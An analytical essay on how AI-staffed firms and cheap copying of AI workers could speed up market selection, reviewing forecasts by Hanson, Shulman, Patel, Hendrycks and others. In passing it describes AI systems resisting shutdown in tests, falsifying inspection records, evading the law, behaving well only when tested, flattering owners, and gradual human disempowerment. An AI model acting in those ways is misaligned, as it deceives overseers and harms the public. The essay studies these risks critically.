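Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. In slides about the essay, Narayanan adds that slow adoption slows invention. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it in real work. He points out that self-driving cars took decades.

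The forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start to improve itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is at stake but says AI could still change human life more than any earlier technology.

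Part of the disagreement is about whether good judgement can replace trials. Suppose one in ten of the changes a company tries is an improvement. If more capable AI managers raised this to one in two, the company would need only a fifth as many trials for each improvement. Each trial would still take as long as before, but a company that could run only a few at a time would improve five times as fast. So capable AI could speed up progress a great deal even if customers reacted no faster, though much of this progress would come from better design rather than from selection.

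Quick tests may not measure that judgement, so it is hard to know how good it would be. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that the tasks easiest to score with benchmarks tend to be the least like complex professional work. An AI manager could pass every programming test and still misjudge whether passengers want an hourly ferry.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's limits would also be weaker inside an AI-staffed company, which has no employees to retrain. But it would still have to wait for its customers, suppliers and regulators, which would be people or organizations of people.

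### Apps, shops, drugs and buildings

How much faster selection could become therefore depends heavily on the industry. The times below are invented to illustrate how the same improvement in staffing can have very different effects.

| Product | Building with human staff | Building with AI staff | Proving | Selection speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 6 months | 2 weeks | 3 months | 2.6 |
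| Shop | 1 year | 8 months | 2 years | 1.1 |
| Drug | 4 years | 2 years | 7 years | 1.2 |
| Apartment building | 3 years | 2.5 years | 10 years | 1.04 |

The app gains most because its makers do almost all the building at a computer and users react quickly. If its makers also automated their experiments and cut proving to one month, selection would be six times as fast as with human staff. A shop's owners have to find premises and then trade for at least a full year, because December sales are a poor guide to July sales. A chain can get precise results sooner by testing a change in many shops, but a new shop still needs time to win regular customers.

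Drug companies could use AI to find promising molecules sooner, but they would still have to follow patients to see whether the drugs help them live longer. Companies sometimes use early indicators instead, and these can be badly wrong. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs known to suppress irregular heartbeats. In 1989 the trial's organizers stopped two of the drugs because patients taking them were dying at a higher rate than patients taking a placebo.

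Builders can learn quickly whether they finished on time and within budget, so selection could soon favour AI planners that schedule work well. But they may not learn for ten winters whether a roof leaks. By then, a builder that replaced its AI planners every year would have used nine later versions, and the company that built the roof might no longer exist.

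## What do forecasts of economies built on copied digital workers assume?

If it takes years to learn whether a shop, drug or building is successful, AI staff would only slightly speed up selection among the organizations that create them. Yet several well-known forecasts describe economies that grow and reorganize far faster than today's. These forecasts make different assumptions about what people can copy, what stays scarce and who the customers are.

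### Copied human minds

In the most detailed of these forecasts, *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) imagines that engineers scan individual human brains and run them as programs with the same memories and mental habits. He calls these programs ems, short for emulations. A firm could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. It would usually copy whole teams together, so their members' shared understandings would carry over.

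Cheap copying lowers wages because, as long as an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another. Hanson estimates that once scans of 1,000 people compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to the software, almost all wages fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. If hardware and utilities cost £1 an hour, few ems would earn more than about £4 an hour.

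Hanson expects this economy to double every few weeks. At three weeks per doubling, output would grow about 165,000-fold in a year. Today, factories can build machines much faster than people can raise and train new workers. In Hanson's economy, factories make the hardware for new workers as fast as they make other equipment. He bases his estimate on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods, and on how growth sped up from foraging to farming to industry, though three eras are a weak basis for predicting a fourth.

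Market feedback would also be faster in Hanson's forecast, because a typical em runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain and most customers would be ems. If an em passenger took a year of its own time to decide whether to use a ferry again, the ferry company would know within nine hours. Hanson also expects buildings and equipment not to last as long, so their faults might appear sooner. The ferry would go no faster, though, and an hour's crossing would feel like six weeks to an em passenger.

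Employers in this economy are highly selective about whom they copy, and most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. Hanson also expects employers to want workers who perform alike but trainees who vary widely, which makes sense if a firm can train many versions of an em and copy only the best. Econlib (2016) objects that employers who copied only a hand-picked few would probably choose humble workaholics with little personal life. If so, we can't use typical human behavior to predict how ems would behave, though Hanson often does.

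### Copies that share a goal

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers brain emulations that would sacrifice themselves for a goal they share with their copies. A group of them, which Shulman calls a superorganism, could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest. Regularly replacing working copies with the saved original would keep their loyalties from drifting.

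Self-interested ems would resist much of this. Shulman argues that when wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for computers. He made a similar argument about intelligent software in general in a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The owner of today's AI workers can already delete and restart them without asking, so she could get many of the same benefits even if the workers had no special loyalty. She would still need them not to resist, and some models have resisted shutdown in tests.

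Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that short-lived copies of one central mind might innovate much less. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and what they learn may be hard to merge. The em that is best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist. He added that property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes, since an em could agree before being copied to end when it could no longer pay its costs. He therefore expected organizations to become somewhat larger, but saw no reason for one to take over the world.

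### From exact copying to faster selection

Patel takes the opposite view on merging. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, written in collaboration with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines that copies of Google's chief executive replace all 30,000 of its middle managers. A central version keeps absorbing what the copies learn. It also produces distilled copies, which are smaller and more specialized. Patel is only 25% sure of the overall picture, but he claims that such companies would "be selected-for at unprecedented speed". His argument goes roughly as follows:

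1. Successful companies don't reproduce, because they consist of people.
2. Owners can copy AI staff exactly.
3. They can therefore use the best company, or the best worker in it, as the pattern for new companies.
4. Selection among companies becomes much faster.

The last step doesn't follow from the others unless the new companies differ in ways that affect their success. Patel gives the example of 100 copies of Elon Musk, each with $100 million to start a company in a different industry. If 60 succeed and 40 fail, the investor may learn which industries suit Musk, but not which version of him to copy next, because all the copies were identical.

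Merging makes this problem worse. Suppose a company runs 100 departments with different methods, and each monthly merger halves the differences between them. After five months only 3% of the differences remain, so the departments are nearly alike before the company has a full year of results. In March's simulation, people who learned quickly from the organization ended up with fewer right answers for much the same reason. The company could merge less often, but then its departments would wait longer for each other's discoveries.

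Patel also assumes that useful feedback arrives quickly. But if a company's customers are people, they take as long as before to decide whether they like the product. Hanson avoids this problem by assuming that customers think a thousand times faster than people do.

Patel compares human companies to bacteria, which have barely changed in three billion years, and AI companies to the more complex cells from which animals and plants evolved. But bacteria copy themselves quickly and accurately. If they have changed so little, something other than poor copying must have held them back. Patel suggests limits on their energy supply and genome size. Companies with exactly copied staff might also face limits unrelated to copying.

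### What would limit growth?

Growth models make some of these limits explicit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, supposes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. The amount of any one kind of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the computing power devoted to it, and α is the computing power needed to do one person's work. If α is 2 for answering passengers' emails, 10 people and 100 units of computing power do as much as 60 people.

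Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless people or machines do more of it or it becomes infinitely valuable. He shows that computers eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + S)

where Q is now the whole economy's computing power, S is the computing power needed to replace everyone who works, and A is the output from each unit. If S stays at 100 while Q grows from 100 to 10,000, the workers' share of output falls from half to 1%. They still earn wages, because each of them saves computing power, but their wages stop rising with output. Like Hanson, Restrepo ties pay to the cost of replicating a worker.

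Even with free copying, the number of workers depends on the supply of computers. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the economy's computers would be enough for 1,000 to 100,000 brains. These estimates are only a very rough guide to the number of AI workers, since Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents working at once in August 2026.

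Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that materials such as rare earth minerals could run short however much computing power there is. They also criticize Restrepo for taking the growth of computing power as given. For microprocessors, the yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though graphics chips kept improving for longer. One of their examples, a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2 (a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules), is out of date because newer models have scored higher.

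The main objection to forecasts of very fast growth is that, until AI can do every task, the tasks it can't do will limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that tasks are "weak links", so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. They model this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. The table shows a simple case where all tasks are equally important, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI workers multiply the output of each automated task by 1,000.

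| Share of tasks automated | Total output if displaced people stop working | Total output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as high | 4 times as high |
| 90% | 10 times | 92 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 917 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

The forecasts depend heavily on what they assume about the last few tasks to be automated and about how easily people change jobs. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and growth that anyone can run online, lets users assume either that people change jobs freely or that they can't change jobs at all.

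If automation continues its historical pattern, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, enough to double output in under three years. The blogger expects automation earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) says that economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because economists consider weak-link bottlenecks serious.

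None of these models shows whether selection would speed up. Restrepo describes a competitive economy without individual firms, Jones and Tonetti use one representative firm, and in *GATE* a single planner makes every investment decision. Growth alone doesn't change how common a practice is. If all bakeries grow tenfold, the share that bake in the afternoon stays the same. But fast growth could help selection. In an economy that doubles every three weeks, half of all capacity is less than three weeks old, so practices can spread quickly if investors know which businesses to copy.

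### One large firm or many?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organizing work inside a company is often cheaper than arranging each piece of it through the market. Patel expects AI to reduce these internal costs so much that firms become far larger. Hadfield and Koh similarly suggest that human traits keep firms from growing without limit. For example, people communicate slowly, and most dislike work, so employers have to monitor them.

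But AI could also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. Mahroum (2025), in *Will AI Kill the Firm*, argues that companies are losing their purpose because software seems able to solve the coordination problems that once justified corporate hierarchies. Suppose a ferry company spends £300 a month coordinating its own bookkeepers, and would spend £500 a month finding and checking an outside firm that did the same work for the same price. The company keeps the work inside. If AI reduces these costs to £30 and £50, it still does. If AI reduces them to £30 and £10, the company should buy from outside. Whether firms grow or shrink therefore depends on which cost ends up lower, and nobody has measured this for AI-staffed organizations.

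Learning gives large firms another advantage. Hadfield and Koh describe a loop in which AI agents' work produces data that improves the agents, and the firm can copy the improvement to all of them. They also cite a model in which firms can combine or separate their capabilities. In the model, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few that operate in many industries as it gets cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm and the capabilities that different markets need become more similar.

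Such firms need not have much market power. Suppose 100 industries each have three specialized companies. If three conglomerates that each operate in every industry replaced all 300, customers in each industry would still have three suppliers to choose from. But selection would be weaker, because a conglomerate could use the profits from its bakeries to keep a bad ferry division open.

*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how concentration might come about. In the mid and late 2030s, many companies that are slow to automate go out of business because they can't compete on price. The biggest companies start most of the successful new firms because they have the most data on which management practices work. Regulators then break up the monopolies, usually with less loss of efficiency than when people ran companies. This is plausible if each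 part can keep a copy of the same staff and data. But the parts would then be nearly identical, so selection among them would have little effect until they diverged.

| Forecast | What can be copied | What stays scarce | Growth | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Human minds, often in teams | Hardware and energy | Doubling every few weeks | Larger, with higher market shares |
| Shulman | Minds that share a goal | Hardware | Perhaps doubling every few weeks | Superorganisms dominate unregulated markets |
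| Patel | AI staff and managers | Computing power, private data | No figure | Much larger, but not necessarily one |
| Hadfield and Koh | AI agents and improvements to them | Legal identity and accountability | No figure | Possible sudden shift to a few large firms |
| *Looking back from 2041* | Automated ways of working | Data on good management | Technology advances 1.5–2 times as fast in 2030–35 | Conglomerates, until regulators intervene |
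| Restrepo | All work | Computing power | Same rate as computing power | Not modelled |
| Jones and Tonetti | Work on automated tasks | Tasks that people still do | 2.5% by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 | Not modelled |

Hanson expects great concentration among firms, but not a single winner. In *The Future of Inequality*, on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that firm sizes will follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third, and so on. With 100 firms, the largest would have about 19% of the total. He thinks probably no firm would have more than a third of the total, and competition could still be strong.

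Shulman suggests that a unified group, or superorganism, might do better than many rivals because it could limit its own copying. If an improved em copied itself as often as it could, wages would fall and its developers would recover little of what they had spent. A superorganism that limited copying could keep the profit and pay for more research. The owner of a secret trading strategy gains from limiting its copies for a similar reason.

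### Selection inside one firm

If one firm did take over an industry, there would be no differences between firms for selection to act on. Its departments might compete instead. Patel suggests that a firm could give more capital, computing power and labour to departments that perform well. The firm would have to keep the departments different on purpose, since exact copying tends to make them alike. A company that ran 50 versions of a practice across 1,000 branches would have more variation than an industry of 20 companies with one version each.

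Selection among departments within a company could also be faster. Head office has full access to the best department, so it can copy that department's AI staff overnight, and it can close the worst department without going through a bankruptcy court. It would still have to wait for customers to react.

The greater difficulty is that head office decides what counts as success. Suppose the only ferry company in a country also owns the only repair yard, which does 100 repairs a year at a cost of £1,000 each. If head office has the yard charge £1,200 per repair, the yard shows a yearly profit of £20,000 and may get more staff. If an independent yard could have done the same work for £800 per repair, the company is spending £20,000 a year more than necessary. With no such yard to compare prices with, the company's managers may not notice. A firm could reduce this problem by letting its departments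 buy from outside suppliers, as long as some remained.

### Predictions that people can already check

Hanson's forecast assumed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems (emulated human brains) arrived. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while other AI systems already do much of the work at some software companies. "Halfway" is hard to measure, but these other systems seem to be arriving first. The order matters for selection because the customers of AI-staffed companies will at first be mostly people, who can't make decisions in nine hours that now take them a year.

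*Looking back from 2041* dates the first fully automated corporations to 2032 and describes most of them as gimmicks that weren't very successful. Andon Labs' shop and café came close to that description by 2026, except that people still did the physical work. The scenario also has companies automating one task at a time rather than using general-purpose agents that work for long periods. Software companies already use such agents a good deal.

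Patel's claim that copies of an AI would rarely misunderstand each other or work against each other has little support so far. In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive and the AI shopkeeper ran on the same model, yet the chief executive often approved the lenient treatment it was supposed to prevent. But Patel was writing about AI that can do nearly anything a person can, so this failure doesn't refute his claim.

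Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake, whether they work in the same firm or in different firms. They compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Tests have since found that even different companies' models make some of the same mistakes.

In software development, AI tools have increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases, which gives early support to the argument about weak links. The difference between 13% and 30% growth in 2040 depends on how soon AI takes over the remaining steps, which this evidence doesn't show. Nobody can yet check whether AI staff lead to one large firm or many.

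## What would faster selection favour, and could people direct it?

Selection spreads whatever helps firms grow or survive under the current rules, however many firms there are. That may be good service or low costs, but it may also be skill at evading the rules or influence over them.

Suppose a hundred ferry companies have to inspect their engines every month, and ten of them record inspections that never took place. The savings let the number of these companies grow by 20% per cycle, while the number of others stays the same. After about 12 cycles, half of the companies falsify their records, although no company has changed its behaviour. Passengers would object if they knew, and so might some of the owners. An owner who told her AI worker only to cut costs may not know that it invents inspections.

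The same competition can favour honesty if the rules are different. If false records save a company £20,000 a year, and inspectors catch 10% of offenders each year and fine them £100,000, the expected annual fine is £10,000, which is less than the saving. If inspectors caught 30%, it would be £30,000, and honest companies would grow faster. A large offender might then spend some of its savings lobbying for fewer inspections.

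Faster selection leaves less time to correct the rules. Suppose a government needs three years to notice the problem and act. If selection cycles last five years, the share of offenders rises from 10% to about 11% in that time. If cycles last six months and offenders have the same advantage per cycle, it rises to 25%.

### One round of selection can be enough

Selection alone takes many rounds to build a complex feature, but a rare type of organization can become common without any new feature. The reader of *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* who imagined a robot that couldn't stop replicating also cites Hanson's space colonists, who burn up shared resources as they spread. These colonists might start out very rare and never become much more complex, yet come to dominate the frontier.

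A company could spread in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 translation agencies staffed by AI workers have ten branches each. The owners of 999 have told their AI managers to stop at ten, but one owner forgot to set a limit. If her agency doubles every month, it will have 10,240 branches after ten months, more than all the others combined, even though it translates no better than they do. It would probably run out of customers or computing power before then, but it might already have taken many of the other agencies' clients.

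### Would competition make AI systems selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems. By selfish he means that a system behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will differ, because companies will adapt them to different purposes.
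2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers will copy, modify or imitate them.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. These are the three conditions for selection, so it will act on AI systems.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.

He illustrates the last step with two companies, one that tells its AI agent never to break the law and one that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when this would be profitable and hard to detect. Hendrycks expects selection to favour other harmful traits too, such as seeming useful without being so, or being hard to switch off. Building scrupulous systems would not solve the problem, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them.

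He argues that competition already erodes safety, citing developers' move from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. This shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems seek power. Having more options is also an advantage only if it has no drawbacks. An agent willing to break the law has more options, for example, but an insurer might charge more to cover the company that uses it.

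Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, but owners often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals because people still decide which systems to develop and release. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

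They also consider whether an AI system might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They answer that the system would have to be selfish already, so hiding it can't explain how selection made the system selfish. But they don't rule out that a system could become deceptive in some other way.

Market competition doesn't have to make a technology dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich note that flying has become much safer while airlines competed, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its workings are harder to understand. Passengers also hear about plane crashes but may never hear about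 a false inspection record.

### Which side does cheap copying help?

Cheap, exact copying makes domestication easier in some ways. An owner who finds a trustworthy AI worker can make a thousand copies without its character drifting, and she can delete a copy that misbehaves. But she controls only her own workers, and the market determines which owners can afford to make more copies.

Suppose one ferry company deletes any worker that falsifies inspections, while another keeps whichever worker earns the most. People control all the copying in both companies. If inspectors rarely catch offenders, the second company still grows faster, and workers that falsify records become more common. These workers need not be selfish or disobedient, since they may be doing what their owner wants. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that domesticated doesn't mean safe, because people have also bred dogs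 to fight. Faster selection among companies could therefore harm the public even if Boudry and Friederich are right about selfishness.

Replacing human staff would also remove people who might refuse to cooperate. If ten engineers know about the false records and each has a 10% chance of reporting them, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. The owner would not face this risk if they replaced the engineers with ten copies of an AI worker that never reports anything.

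*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) partly reconciles the two sides. It agrees with Boudry and Friederich that people select AI for usefulness, and concludes that the danger is flattery rather than domination. Hendrycks had also predicted that AI systems would tell users what they want to hear. An owner who opens more branches wherever the AI manager's reports are most encouraging may therefore copy the manager that flatters most, even if another runs its branch better.

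### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. People now influence companies and governments partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because these institutions need them. Companies need people to make things and to buy them. Wages and other payments for labour equal about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army and police.

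If AI systems did the work, competition would press companies and governments to use fewer people, and those that refused would lose out to those that did. People would earn less, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits might depend less on their citizens' support, as states funded by oil revenue often do. Kulveit and colleagues add that if people who had lost their wages turned to the government for support, they would become more dependent on it just as it came to need them less. In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy does, while in the extreme version they can't afford land, energy or food.

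*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. Progress could stall if, for example, people lost their wages and companies then lost too many customers to keep paying for better AI.

It also matters who receives the profits. If a ferry company replaces its staff with AI workers, the money it saves goes to its owner or to passengers through lower fares. People would still decide how to spend it, although the owner might have far more influence than her former employees. For the economy to stop serving people altogether, companies would have to spend most of their income on each other and pay little to any human owner.

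Selection could favour companies that pay nothing out to human owners. Suppose two companies of equal size each earn 20% a year on their capital. One pays half of its profits to its owner and grows by 10% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the second is nearly six times as large as the first. Human owners usually want to take some money out eventually. A company without human members would have no such owners, but it would still need enough profitable investments to keep growing by 20% a year.

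### Can selection between groups help?

A practice that loses within every group can still spread if groups that use it do better than other groups. Zhong and colleagues used their model of people doing creative work with AI to study this. In each generation, everyone copies the most skilled person they can find. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better. Using AI makes the copies more accurate but also more alike, and letting AI do most of the work has a stronger effect than asking it for suggestions.

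The table applies the model's formula to 1,000 people, with invented starting values. Without AI, a copier most often ends up 4 points below the person copied, with a spread of 1. As in one of the paper's comparisons, asking AI for suggestions reduces the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, while letting AI do most of the work halves both.

| Use of AI | Average copier's skill, relative to the person copied | Best copier's skill, relative to the person copied |
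|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| Suggestions | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| Most of the work | −1.7 | +1.7 |

Letting AI do most of the work spreads because people who do it are more skilled on average, and people tend to adopt the habits of those more skilled than themselves. But a population that does this eventually falls behind, because its best results are worse and the next generation copies the best person.

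The researchers then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One started without AI, one had a few people who asked it for suggestions, and one had a few who let it do most of the work. Asking for suggestions eventually spread to everyone when 85% of encounters were reserved for people's own group, but letting AI do most of the work took over when people mixed freely. In a test with other settings, more than 90% of encounters had to be reserved for people's own group for asking for suggestions to spread to everyone.

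Zhong and colleagues say the model lacks strong empirical support, and it describes people's habits rather than companies replacing staff. If companies behave similarly, though, cheap copying between them could be harmful, because a practice with quick benefits would spread to every company before the holdouts had time to show better long-term results. Trade secrets might then protect useful variety, though they would also slow the spread of good practices.

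### Where people could direct selection

Hendrycks proposes giving AI systems better motives, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. People could also change which companies grow by intervening at the points listed in the table.

| Point | What people could do | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Buy from companies that behave well | Buyers can recognize them, and have money and a choice |
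| Ownership | Copy only the branches they approve of | Owners want more than growth, and can survive growing more slowly |
| Licensing | Let only approved AI workers or companies operate | Tests reveal bad behaviour, and companies can't avoid the regulator |
| Liability | Make companies pay for the harm they cause | Victims can trace the harm to a company that can pay |
| Limits on copying | Restrict how many copies a company makes, or how fast | Somebody can count the copies and stop unauthorized ones |

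To direct selection, buyers have to judge companies accurately enough. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which people give extra resources to AI systems whose behaviour they like, or restore them after failures. In the model, behaving well slows a system's reproduction. If people direct their help too inaccurately, selection favours no good behaviour, even when the systems can't restore themselves.

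Suppose, for example, that good behaviour lowers a company's growth by 5 percentage points per cycle, and buyers add 20 points to the growth of any company they think behaves well. If buyers judge 60% of companies correctly, 60% of good companies and 40% of bad ones get this bonus. Good companies then gain 4 points more than bad ones on average, which is less than the 5 they lose by behaving well. If buyers judge 70% correctly, good companies gain 8 points more and grow faster overall. A hospital or a government might reach this accuracy by inspecting its suppliers, but a passenger buying a £10 ticket probably would not.

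Licensing could work better if regulators required every copy to match the version they tested, but an AI worker might behave well only when it recognizes a test.

Liability works badly when companies are cheap to found and have few assets. Suppose a £20,000 safety measure would prevent a 5% yearly chance of an accident that does £1 million of harm. The expected harm is £50,000 a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would buy the measure. A company with only £100,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is £5,000 a year and it does better without the measure. An owner could divide a large business into many such companies. Compulsory insurance for the full £1 million would remove most of this advantage, as long as insurers could tell which companies had taken precautions.

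Limits on copying would give people more time to notice problems. If companies could double their branches only once a year, the translation agency without a limit would need ten years instead of ten months to reach 10,240 branches. Boudry and Friederich say people must always control copying for AI to remain domesticated. But a limit would also slow companies that people would like to see spread, and a country that imposed one alone might lose business to countries that didn't.

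These controls can also weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can turn economic power into political influence, so a company that grew by evading a rule could use its profits to get the rule weakened. If people also lost their wages, they would have less money to support its competitors.
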